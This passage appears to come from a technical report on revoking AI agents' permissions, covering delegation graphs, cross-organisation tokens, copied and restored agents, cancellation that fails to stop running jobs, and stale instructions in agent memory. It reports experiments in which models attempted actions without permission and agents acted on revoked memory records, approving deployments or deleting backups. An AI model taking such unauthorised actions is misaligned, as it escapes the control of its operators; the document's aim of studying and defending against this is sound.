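An access list printed the day before would show the same two names in both organisations. A report of which parties are connected by a chain of grants would also be identical. In both, the organisation connects to the manager and the agent, and the manager connects to the agent. The organisations differ only in whether the agent also has a direct grant, which makes no difference to its access until the manager's grant is revoked.

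Such hidden differences multiply quickly. Let N be the number of parties besides the owner. Choi and colleagues prove that at least

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

different grant histories can produce identical access today, with identical connections between every pair of parties, and still require different decisions after some future revocation.

The proof starts with a single chain in which the owner grants access to party 1, party 1 to party 2, and so on up to party N. It then adds shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one party along the chain. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none changes who has access or who connects to whom, because the chain already makes those connections. Each shortcut may be present or absent, which gives the number above. If every other grant to the party at a shortcut's end is revoked, that party keeps its access only if the shortcut exists. Two histories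 that differ by even one shortcut will therefore need different decisions at some point.

With two parties besides the owner, the formula gives two histories, those of organisations A and B. With ten, it gives 2^45, or about 35 trillion. A system needs only 45 bits to tell those histories apart, one for each possible shortcut, and these fit in six bytes. But a list of who has access now doesn't contain those bits, so the list is not enough to revoke access correctly.

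A system that keeps only part of the record will make mistakes, however well it reasons. Suppose each of *m* shortcuts is as likely to exist as not, and the system retains *b* bits of information about them. Asked about a shortcut chosen at random, it will be wrong at least a fraction *p* of the time, where *p* is the value between 0 and ½ that satisfies

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) = 1 − *b*/*m*.

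A system that retains half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time. One that retains none can only guess.

An organisation can keep a smaller record by letting each party hold a permission from only one source at a time. But organisation B's agent could then hold only one of its two grants, the manager's or the direct one, and would lose its safeguard against the manager's departure.

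### Testing language models on revocation

Some operators may want to let an agent infer from its notes whether it still has permission. Choi and colleagues tested several models on pairs of invented episodes. Both episodes in a pair have the same parties, current access, upcoming revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always answering "allow" scores zero.

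Four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) each attempted 16 pairs: Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4.

| What the model received | Pairs correct out of 16, for the four models |
|---|---|
| A short extract of past events | 0, 0, 0 and 2 |
| The extract and a trusted decision from the permission system | 16, 16, 16 and 15 |
| The extract and a dummy reply in the same format | 0, 0, 0 and 0 |

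The trusted decision gave the models the answer, so the high scores show only that they followed it. The dummy replies show that the format alone did not help. The low scores don't prove poor reasoning, because a short extract may leave out the grant that matters. In a separate test of 32 pairs of episodes, the two episodes in each pair had identical extracts. GPT-5.6 got no pairs right with the extracts and 30 right with the full history.

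In another test, Qwen and Gemma had difficulty keeping good notes. They received events eight at a time and updated a memory of limited size after each batch. The memory had room for an exact record of the grants. When given that record, Qwen answered 94 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma answered 88. With their own notes, they answered 57 and 61. Gemma sometimes kept a grant in its notes but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. In other cases, it answered wrongly even though its notes held enough information to answer correctly. The comparison slightly favours the exact record, because the models were told that the record was complete but that their notes might have gaps.

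The most practical result is that checking each action against the permission record blocked the actions Qwen attempted without permission. In 128 episodes where the system treated the record as mere advice, Qwen attempted eight such actions, and the system carried out all eight. In a separate 128 episodes where the system checked each action against the record, Qwen again attempted eight, and the system blocked them all. The episodes were synthetic and covered few models, so the exact scores may not carry over to a working company. The case for keeping the record outside the model and checking it before each action doesn't depend on those scores.

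### Delegation between organisations

Inside one company, an administrator can keep the whole delegation graph in one place, but when agents work across companies, often nobody has the whole graph. Suppose the reporting agent asks an agent at an outside forecasting firm for help and needs to give it access to some sales figures.

An agent can pass on permissions through OAuth token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardised in 2020. The reporting agent presents its token to an issuer and receives a new one, usually with narrower permissions, for the forecasting agent to use. The standard doesn't require a lasting link between the two tokens. An issuer can record the link and revoke both together, as HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, does with the tokens it issues. If the issuer doesn't do this, the forecasting agent's token can keep working until it expires, even after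 the company revokes the reporting agent's token.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, token exchange makes access easier to revoke because every new token passes through a central issuer, but this also slows each delegation. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let a token's holder narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. The reporting agent can add a restriction, such as "only March figures", and pass the resulting token to the forecasting agent, which can narrow it again for a third agent. A service can verify the restrictions from the token itself, but the issuer has no record that the narrower tokens exist or who holds them.

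The paper describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, the notification system that CAEP builds on, and to OpenID Provider Commands, which lets a login provider order a service to end a user's session. Both can notify services that somebody has lost access, but each service must still work out which tokens further down the chain depended on that access and which have another source.

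### VERA's method

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a way to make that determination when several organisations share agents. Under their method, a party loses its permission only if every chain from the owner to it used the withdrawn grant. Let *G* be the delegation graph, *e* the withdrawn grant and reach(*G*) the set of parties with a valid chain. The parties that should lose their permission are

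reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*).

To apply the rule, a program lists everyone who has a valid chain before the withdrawal and everyone who has one afterwards, then cancels the permission of those missing from the second list. The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. The rule resembles Griffiths and Wade's but doesn't depend on the order in which permissions were granted, so Yasmin would keep her permission to delete rows.

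Most of the design lets an outside firm check the result without relying on a central register. Each organisation signs the grants its agents make. It also signs a complete list of the grants each of its agents has accepted, so that nobody can make an agent look unsupported by leaving one out. The organisations also sign a list of everyone who had the permission before the withdrawal. For each party on that list, the evidence must show either a surviving chain of grants or that all the party's remaining grants come from parties that have also lost the permission. Checking the signatures for 2,000 agents takes just under half a second, but services do this only when a revocation arrives, not before every action.

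Liu and colleagues also warn about withdrawing several grants at once. Suppose the company withdraws the engineer's and the support manager's permissions together, and its software calculates each withdrawal's effect separately on the original graph. Each calculation still includes the other chain, so the reporting agent keeps its access even though both chains are gone. In almost 40,000 simulated withdrawals of two to four grants, this shortcut missed somebody who should have lost access about 21% of the time. The software can avoid the error by removing all the grants before it calculates, or by updating the graph after each one.

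Liu and colleagues tested how often the simpler rules go wrong. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had permission from more than one source. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of single grants. Removing everything downstream gave the right result in 36% of them, and it cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases chosen because that agent had another source of permission. Following chains only to the edge of one organisation gave the right result in 49%, and it missed at least one affected agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation.

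VERA's perfect score on these withdrawals means little, because its own rule defined the right answer. The 20 repeats tested whether the software behaved consistently, so the evidence about how often agents have several sources comes from 25 cases that the researchers designed. They also examined 28 applications by other developers and found a component with more than one incoming connection in 31 of 47 workflow graphs. This suggests that sharing is common, although a connection in a workflow is not necessarily a grant of permission.

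The method also assumes that any one valid source is enough to support a permission, so a permission that needs approval from two managers would require a different formula. It assumes too that organisations don't sign contradictory records and that notice of the revocation arrives, though VERA doesn't deliver that notice. Firms that adopt the method would have to show each other part of their delegation graphs, which some may not want to do.

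### Copied, replaced and restored agents

Unlike an employee, an agent can run alongside an identical copy of itself or be restored from a backup to an earlier state. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a separate paper from the one on long-running agents, examines what happens to permissions in these cases.

Suppose the support agent has €1,000 left in its refund budget and the company copies it for a busy weekend. If the copy also gets the full €1,000, the two can pay out €2,000 without either exceeding its limit. If the company instead replaces the agent with a new version, and the server crashes after the new one starts but before the old one stops, both can issue refunds. Restoring an agent from a backup is the most direct way to undo a revocation. If the company withdraws one of the agent's permissions in March and restores the agent in April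 from a February backup, the old credential comes back too. Any service that checks only the agent's files will find them identical to a version it once accepted.

Zhu and Wang separate an agent's permission from its files. A ledger outside the agent gives every copy, replacement or restored version a new identity, even if its files exactly match those of an earlier version. The ledger also records which agent it came from and how much of the budget has been used. Copies have to divide what is left, and the used portion is not restored. In one test, an agent had used 90 of 100 units when a new version replaced it, and the new version could use only the remaining 10.

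Each agent's record also lists all its ancestors. To revoke an ancestor's permission, the company adds that ancestor to a list of withdrawn identities, and the system refuses any protected action by an agent descended from it. The company doesn't have to find or message every copy. A copy that has been offline for a month fails the check the first time it tries a protected action. This rule is stricter than VERA's, since each agent draws its permission from a single parent. To keep a descendant working, the company has to issue a new grant that doesn't derive from the withdrawn one.

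Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, tested the design on 32 cases, of which 14 called for permission and 18 for refusal. It got all 32 right. A simpler rule that checked each new agent separately against its parent's limits got 29 right but let copies duplicate their parent's permissions. A rule that accepted any agent whose session was still live got 14 right. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simpler rules, so the scores show that the prototype follows its specification but don't measure how often these problems occur in practice. They also stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement, and each time exactly one version was active after recovery.

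The protection covers only actions that go through the ledger's check. A service that accepts the agent's old password directly would bypass it. The ledger also always has to be available, because the system refuses protected actions when it can't confirm the current record. The design assumes that nobody can rewrite the ledger or return it to an earlier version. If the company restores the ledger itself from the February backup, the March revocation disappears.

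## Jobs and agents already running

After the company cancels the engineer's credentials and the grants she made, services refuse new requests that rely on them. But a job that a service accepted earlier may continue without making any such request. The service checked her permission at the start, and the rest of the work may run on another company's machine, under another credential, with no further check.

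### A purchase that goes through anyway

In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside service. A remote worker completes the reservation after the agent has gone. The kitchen-appliance company could have the same problem when it restocks spare parts. Suppose that on her last afternoon the engineer starts a purchasing agent that runs on a token issued under her permission. At 4:40 the agent asks a supplier to hold 200 mixer motors. A minute later it puts a message in a logistics firm's queue, asking the firm to buy them. The firm's worker, a program that reads the queue, has its own account with the supplier.

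The company then takes three steps to stop the agent.

| Time | Step | What it reached | What it did not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | The company cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement | The agent's remaining steps, if it honours the request | The reservation and the message |
| 5:01 | The company revokes the agent's token | New requests that carry the token | The message, which the queue accepted at 4:41 |
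| 5:02 | The agent's process exits | Everything that process was doing on the company's server | The worker, which runs elsewhere |

At 5:20 the worker reads the message and buys the motors. The supplier checks the worker's account and finds it in order. Neither the queue nor the supplier has any reason to look at the agent's token again, so its revocation makes no difference. (If the supplier held reservations for only half an hour, the purchase would have failed, but the company would have had the supplier's expiry rule to thank, not its own precautions.)

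### Four signs that work has stopped

The purchase still happens at 5:20, even though an administrator checking at 5:03 would correctly find that the agent has acknowledged the cancellation, its process has ended, its token no longer works, and the company's own outgoing queue is empty.

An acknowledged cancellation shows that someone received the request to stop and accepted it or tried to carry it out. The work may still be running, and so may any smaller jobs already handed off to others.

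When a process ends, that shows only that one program on one machine has stopped running. Agents often start work that runs elsewhere, such as a timer, a job on a remote server or a callback that another company's system will make later. All of these can still run after the original process has ended.

A revoked token rules out new requests wherever services check with its issuer, but not operations that a service has already prepared.

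An empty local queue shows only that no messages were waiting there when somebody checked. The administrator might find both the company's outgoing queue and the logistics firm's incoming queue empty while a message is still in transit between them.

### What the protocols promise about cancellation

Two open standards govern much of this traffic, and neither guarantees that a cancelled job stops. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents call tools on other servers, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to one another.

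The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July revision, sets the rules for cancelling ordinary requests. A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work and send no reply. In such a standard, "should" allows exceptions, and the server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The caller should ignore any reply that arrives late. A caller that follows these rules therefore gets no usable reply, whether the server stopped a payment or completed it.

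To stop a running tool, the Model Context Protocol toolkit for the Ruby programming language passes it a signal that long-running code can check from time to time. The toolkit doesn't force the tool to stop, and if the tool finishes anyway, the server withholds the reply.

The Model Context Protocol handles longer work through an extension called *Tasks*. The server gives the caller a task number for checking progress. If the caller asks to cancel, the server must acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement and may end as completed.

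The acknowledgement also used to include more information. Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), cancelling a task returned its final state, but the reply is now empty. The current rules let the caller delete its own record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. A company removing somebody should instead keep the task number and check until the task reaches a final status, preferably before the task's time limit passes, after which the server may delete the record.

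When the agent's process dies, its connections close. For an ordinary request sent over the web, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, but tasks exist partly so that a caller can crash, restart and collect the result later. Killing the agent may therefore cancel a short request and leave the two-hour job running.

According to Zhu and Wang, A2A also specifies only an attempt to cancel. They regard this as the right design for remote work, since a server can't guarantee that it will stop a task that may already be too far along to stop. It is a mistake, though, to treat the acknowledgement of a cancel request as proof that the task has stopped.

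### Cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks

Cancellation can fail even when all the work happens on one machine. In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used no language model. Each ran a small workflow of ordinary functions, with a tool that wrote one line to a log when its action could no longer be undone. Khan cancelled the run, or let a deadline pass, while the tool was still working. A framework failed if it reported that the run had stopped and the line appeared in the log afterwards.

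Khan wrote down these criteria before running the tests, and each verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments. In the table, "late action" marks a failure.

| Framework | Cancellation, tool on a separate thread | Cancellation, interruptible tool | Deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No result | Stopped |
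| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action | Stopped | Stopped, or refused to set the deadline |
| CrewAI | Late action | No result | Action completed before the error appeared |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late action | Late action |

All five Python frameworks failed to stop a tool running on a separate thread, which runs alongside the main program. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside. The framework can stop waiting for the tool and report the run as cancelled, but the thread continues to the end of its function. Cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks with a result for interruptible tools. These tools return control to the main program at intervals, and the program can end them at those points. The same logic failed in LangGraph.js because JavaScript has no way to interrupt this kind of work once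 it has begun.

An operator is unlikely to know which kind of tool a framework is running, because two refund tools might behave identically for a year and differ only when somebody presses "cancel".

Even in the cases with clean results, interrupting the local function doesn't recall a request it has already sent. If the refund tool has asked a bank to pay €120 and is waiting for confirmation, cancelling the tool ends the wait but doesn't withdraw the payment request.

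The frameworks differed more over deadlines. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in deadline for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, which partly explains those two failures. The OpenAI framework does not allow its deadline to be attached to a tool it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids a false report that the tool has stopped. CrewAI also avoided a false report, though oddly, by keeping the caller waiting past the deadline, letting the action finish and only then raising the timeout error. Someone who reads "timed out" and issues the refund again would pay the customer twice.

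Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each step of a job so that it can resume after a crash, because moving to sturdier infrastructure is a common suggestion. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when the tool sends a heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is still working. A tool without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same tool with heartbeats stopped in time. Actions also took effect after a deadline had passed. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, but they could easily surprise an operator who hasn't read it.

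These tests show that late actions are possible in current software and how they happen, but not how often. Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and confirmed two independent reports of cancelled work that continued, one for LangGraph and one for LlamaIndex. The LlamaIndex report also describes work continuing after a timeout, which Khan's own test of that framework did not reproduce. Each failure can do no more damage than the action in progress at the time. For one support agent, that might be a single refund, but 50 copies of the agent could issue 50 refunds.

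### Checking each action as it takes effect

Since the framework may lose track of its own threads, Khan uses a separate program, SoundGate, to control which actions go ahead. Every tool must submit its action to SoundGate and wait for a release before acting. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate marks the run as cancelled and refuses all later actions from it. The stray thread still reaches the line of code that pays the refund, but SoundGate blocks the payment. In Khan's tests, this method blocked the late actions on all six frameworks.

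SoundGate adds about a millisecond to each action that changes something. Getting every tool to use it is harder. If developers add the check tool by tool and forget one, that tool acts unchecked and nobody notices. In Khan's stronger arrangement, the operating system blocks all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with a visible error the first time it runs. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need separate restrictions. SoundGate also can't withdraw an approval, so an action approved a moment before the cancellation still goes ahead.

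SoundGate would not have prevented the mixer motor purchase if the company alone had used it. The purchasing agent finished its part at 4:41, 19 minutes before the first cancellation, and the worker that bought the motors belongs to another firm. The supplier's own system would have had to refuse the purchase.

### Certifying that nothing further can happen

Zhu and Wang designed their protocol for work spread across several organisations. It is meant to certify that a withdrawn source of permission, here the engineer's grant, cannot cause any further action at any service on an agreed list.

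First the company makes what Zhu and Wang call a cut. A central ledger gives each source of permission a version number. At the cut, the ledger retires the engineer's current version, and from then on nobody can issue, extend or pass on permission under it. The same ledger entry fixes the list of services the certificate will cover and the list of messages already sent under her permission.

The cut stops new grants but does not stop the worker, which already has its instructions. So each service on the list installs its own check at the last point where it can still refuse an action. For the supplier that point is the moment before it confirms a purchase. Once the check is in place, the supplier refuses any purchase that depends on the retired version, whoever submits it. (Work that also has another valid source of permission can continue, but only after the system has explicitly switched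 it to that source.)

News of the cut takes time to travel, so services may accept some actions after the cut and before their checks start. The protocol records these instead of pretending that they didn't happen. Each service keeps a numbered log. Let *b* be the position in that log where the check began. For every action still open at the cut or accepted after it, the service must show that the action's position *k* satisfies

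*k* < *b*

and must sign a receipt for it. Each service compares positions only within its own log, so the method doesn't depend on clocks in different companies agreeing.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because two services can each report that they have nothing left to do while a message travels between them. Every message therefore has a unique identifier, and the following three sets must match exactly:

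messages sent = messages on the list fixed at the cut = messages settled.

A message is settled when a listed service has accepted it as a job, a check has rejected it, or it has expired under an enforced deadline. If a service accepted it, the service must also account for the resulting job. Comparing message totals would be easier but less safe, because the totals would still agree if one message went missing and another arrived twice.

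In the mixer-motor case, suppose the company revokes the worker's access at 5:00, but the supplier only starts checking for revocations at 5:10. The worker's purchase attempt at 5:20 fails, but an attempt at 5:05 would have gone through, and the supplier would have issued a receipt.

### Yes, no or unknown

Each service sends a signed statement, and a separate program combines the statements into one of three answers. "Yes" means every check is in place, every message is settled and no remaining work depends on the withdrawn permission. "No" means somebody has found a live job, an unsettled message or an action accepted after a check began. "Unknown" covers missing, outdated or contradictory evidence. A single live job is enough to make the result "no", even if another service doesn't answer.

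The protocol never changes "unknown" to "yes", however long the company waits. Some services can't list their pending jobs, block them or guarantee that they expire. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can reliably judge such a service from outside, because two services could give identical responses while only one held a pending purchase. A company that depends on such a supplier may never get a "yes". It can cut the supplier off from its systems or accept the risk, but it can't honestly record the removal as complete.

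Most dashboards show a service as either green or red, so a service that doesn't respond is usually given one of those statuses by default. With a third status, the administrator at least knows whom to call.

### The late-action tests

To test which part of the protocol stops an action, Zhu and Wang ran a separate worker program that had scheduled one before anyone intervened. In the main comparison, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway, and the conditions differed only in the measures taken in between.

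| Measures taken | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, the cut and the check | 2 | Refused in both |
| The cut and the check, then a restart from saved records | 1 | Refused |
| The cut and the check, with a program still holding older records | 1 | Refused |

The second row is the most useful to an administrator. The scheduled action still went through after a cut that resembles a company withdrawing a permission centrally and preventing anyone from renewing it. The refusals in the lower rows are less surprising because they follow almost directly from programming the check to refuse that kind of action.

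The seven runs belong to a set of 17 cases, all of which gave the expected result. In two of the others, Zhu and Wang left out evidence about a service, and the program correctly returned "unknown". They also wrote a second program to check the records independently. It gave the same result in all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records they had altered to test it.

The set of cases is small, and the researchers who designed the protocol also chose them. No outside service took part. Each "action" was a harmless entry in a local file, so the tests can't show how long a real supplier would take to install its check, or what that would cost. Zhu and Wang didn't test whether revoking a token or ending a process stops work. They argue from the definitions that neither is enough, and the mixer-motor purchase shows why the argument is sound. Khan's results are better evidence about software that people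 use, though they cover single runs on single machines. Both papers support placing the deciding check where the action takes effect.

Adopting the full protocol would require a lot from the company's partners. The logistics firm's worker buys with its own account, so the supplier can apply the check only if each purchase request records who authorized the work. Few suppliers are likely to collect that information today, and a supplier with thousands of customers may see little reason to start for one of them. The company could still get part of the benefit by building the check into its own payments database, where the most expensive actions take effect.

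The certificate also depends on the list of services being complete. If the supplier is listed but can't provide evidence, the answer is "unknown", but if nobody listed it, the answer may be "yes" while the worker is still reading its queue. The scheduler that starts the engineer's nightly job at two has to be on the list too. An instruction in the agent's memory that will prompt a new purchase next month is even harder to find, because no job exists yet.

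The certificate also doesn't undo anything. If the worker buys the motors at 5:05, the company can receive a valid "yes" that evening and a delivery of 200 motors the following week. To send them back, somebody with current permission has to start a new transaction.

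## Instructions left in an AI agent's memory

The refund instruction that the engineer stored last autumn is a sentence in a database. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent's software adds that sentence to the text the model reads. Cancelling the engineer's account, keys, grants and jobs doesn't prevent this, because the agent reads the sentence under its own permission.

### Text the agent reads again

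A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless somebody retrains it. Each time the support agent starts work, a program assembles the text the model reads, and the engineer may have written several parts of it. The system prompt contains the agent's standing instructions. Configuration files list its tools and often add instructions. A scheduler may submit a prompt she wrote, such as a request to email the refund totals to a certain address every Monday. The agent's memory supplies stored records that seem relevant to the task.

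The program usually labels each message with a role, such as "developer" or "user". The label shows how the text entered the conversation but not who wrote it or whether that person still works for the company. Adding names to the records would help only if the software checked them against a current list of staff, and if nobody could store a record under someone else's name.

System prompts and configuration files are the easiest to review, since there are few of them and a colleague can read them in an afternoon. The scheduler can list its prompts. An agent's memory is harder to review because it may hold thousands of records, most of which nobody has looked at since the agent stored them.

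### Whose instructions a model should follow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out whose instructions OpenAI's models should follow. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on the models, then those from users. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. An instruction stops applying if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the model suspects a mistake. The *Model Spec* does not list the departure of the person who wrote an instruction as a reason to stop following it.

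Under these rules, the refund instruction has no authority of its own if a memory tool returns it, but it ranks as an instruction from the company if the company's software pastes it as plain text into the developer's message.

OpenAI announced a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an updated ranking of instructions among the additions, but no rule for a person whose authority has ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the new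 one probably still lacks such a rule.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "principals" for those whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. A party's role in the conversation determines whether Claude should treat it as an operator or a user. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information, not commands. The same applies to text that one copy of Claude receives back from another copy it directs. These rules don't separately address former operators.

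For system prompts, tying authority to a role makes sense. The engineer wrote the agent's instructions on the company's behalf, and they shouldn't all lapse because she resigned. But that leaves the company to find the ones it no longer wants. Treating stored text as information is also weaker protection than it sounds. "The refund limit is €200" isn't a command, yet a model that believes it will pay a €120 refund. (Both developers warn, in any case, that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.)

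### How a stored record comes back

Most agent memories find records by similarity. When the agent stores a record, a program converts its text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each new question in the same way and returns the records whose lists are closest. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a record *r* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

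similarity(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (|*q*| |*r*|).

This formula does not depend on a record's age, its author or whether it is still valid. A customer's refund request will match any record about refunds, old or new.

Many memory systems also keep outdated records on purpose. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one invalid but doesn't delete it, which Shen and colleagues call soft revocation. This lets an auditor find out in June what the agent's memory held in January, and it prevents a mistaken update from erasing data. The mark has no effect unless a program checks it before passing the record to the model. In a typical application, the model receives only the record's text, without the date or mark.

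Suppose the support manager adds a record in March that reads "Pass any refund above €50 to a person", and the memory system marks the engineer's older record invalid. A search that doesn't check for this mark may return both records, leaving the model with two contradictory instructions and nothing to show which is current.

### The September 2026 experiment

Shen and colleagues tested whether five memory systems return revoked records and whether agents then act on them. They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked text that permitted or ordered a harmful action and a current policy that prohibited it.

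In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software deployment. The researchers put this policy and its replacement into the memory, with the old one marked as revoked, and then asked an ordinary question about a deployment. The memory returned the records closest to the question, and the model had to decide whether to approve. Nine models each ran ten trials in each of two memory configurations, and they approved the deployment in 140 of the 180 trials (77.8%).

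The two configurations that returned revoked records with marks an application could see were Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with a protective setting switched off. Both returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Shen and colleagues say the revoked policies ranked higher because they tended to use more absolute phrases, which similarity search favours.

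Across all nine scenarios, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Without the revoked record in view, they never took it in 2,430 trials, so the record was clearly responsible. The rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of them cheaper, faster models. The three flagship models ranged from 33.3% to 58.9%, so paying for a more capable model was no reliable protection. A model can't reason its way to the right policy if nothing it reads identifies the current one. (Choi and colleagues' tests of models reasoning about withdrawn grants ran into a similar shortage of information.)

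The researchers then tried several remedies on the same trials.

| Remedy | Unsafe actions in 1,620 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 699 (43.1%) |
| A prompt telling the model to disregard outdated facts | 603 (37.2%) |
| A filter that checks the model's chosen action | 293 (18.1%) |
| A filter at the store that returns only records not marked as revoked | 0 |

The prompt asked the models to ignore outdated facts without telling them which facts were outdated. One model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, took the unsafe action 78 times with the prompt and 70 times without it. The filter on actions performed better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a working system would not have. The filter at the store did not rely on any model's judgment.

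In four scenarios, nothing in the system prompt opposed the unsafe action, and agents took it in 81.0% of trials. In the other five, the system prompt forbade the action, and the rate was 12.9%. One scenario, about deleting backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions in this second group, and without it the rate falls to 4.6%. Putting the €50 limit in the support agent's system prompt would therefore probably help, but the experiment can't show how much. The researchers never ran the same scenario with and without a prohibition, and the models might have avoided some actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without one.

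In three of the four scenarios without a prohibition, the agent's memory contained an outdated policy. In the fourth, it contained a command to grant access. Agents obeyed the command in 63.9% of trials and followed the outdated policies in 86.7%. A single scenario is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern that a former operator's statements of fact can influence agents at least as much as her orders.

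### What the systems do by default

Shen and colleagues claim in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default, but this claim is too broad. With its default settings, mem0 withheld every record that the researchers had marked as expired, and its agents took no unsafe action in 810 trials. When the researchers changed only the setting that controls this, the number of unsafe actions rose to 341. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the failure lies in retrieval, but half of the 1,620 trials used a configuration that isn't mem0's default.

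The broad claim is closer to the truth when nobody marks the old record by hand. In a second set of tests, each system received ordinary text describing the policy change and had to work out that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Researchers write both records directly | System reads about the change in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns the revoked record | Marks the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
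| mem0, normal settings | Withholds the revoked record | Marks it in none |
| langmem | Deletes the old record | Marks it in none |
| cognee | Deletes the old record | Marks it in none |
| Zep | Can't accept a record that is already revoked | Marks it in 6 of 9, but hides the mark from applications |

The right-hand column is closer to the kitchen-appliance company's situation, where the support manager is more likely to tell the agent about the new limit than to edit database fields. The mark would then usually not exist, so a filter that relies on it would have nothing to remove. With no remedy in place, agents took the unsafe action in 364 of 810 of these trials on Zep but in only 81 on Graphiti and 44 on cognee, perhaps because the text often made clear which policy had replaced the other.

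The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens at real companies. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that the old policy was always the dangerous one, and none of the nine models were from Anthropic. The model calls for the whole study cost about $79, so an operator could afford to run a similar test on its own agent.

### A guard between the agent and its memory

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for applications that can't change their memory system. It removes any record with a visible mark, then looks for pairs of remaining records that seem to contradict each other and withholds the older one. The guard treats two records as contradictory if they share at least 45% of the shorter record's significant words and also differ in a way that suggests a conflict, such as stating different amounts.

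Where marks were visible, the guard necessarily matched the filter at the store because both read the same field. It did poorly on Zep, where the marks are hidden. Unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked records. Zep splits a policy into several smaller facts and revokes only some of them, and the wording of the facts doesn't show which ones were revoked.

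When the systems had to detect the change themselves, the guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records they returned. On Graphiti and cognee, agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it. On mem0, however, it prevented every unsafe action, which the filter at the store did not do. An earlier version of the guard used the order of search results to guess which of two undated records was older. On one system, that version kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the unsafe rate from zero to 100%. The finished guard keeps both records when it can't date them and reports the conflict.

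The word-overlap check would probably miss the engineer's instruction. "Approve refunds of up to €200 without asking" and "Pass any refund above €50 to a person" have about four significant words each and share only "refund". That 25% overlap is well below the threshold, although any employee would see the contradiction.

Deleting revoked records, or reliably leaving them out of searches, is more dependable. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) tested agents that listed patients' medication from documents, some of which the researchers later revoked. Software removed each revoked document, or the notes derived from it, before the agent's next use. In 288 later uses, no agent listed a drug whose only supporting document had been revoked. This mostly confirms that the removal software worked, since the researchers ran no comparison with the removal switched off. A company that needs the history can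 still keep it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version but leaves them out of searches unless somebody asks for them.

### Summaries, rules and journals

Removing the original record may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write something else. Suppose the agent approved a €120 refund in November, then noted that refunds of this size don't need review. The company deletes the engineer's instruction in March, but the note remains. The agent wrote it, nothing marks it as invalid, and a search for the engineer's name won't find it.

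Shen and colleagues measured this effect on Graphiti. After an agent acted on a revoked policy, they stored its decision and gave related tasks to three new agents in turn. They kept the store's filter on, which had prevented every unsafe action in the main experiment. When they stored the decision as an explicit record, the first new agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of 356 runs, and the third in 83.1%. The filter removed the revoked policy as designed but left the record of the earlier decision, which counted as current.

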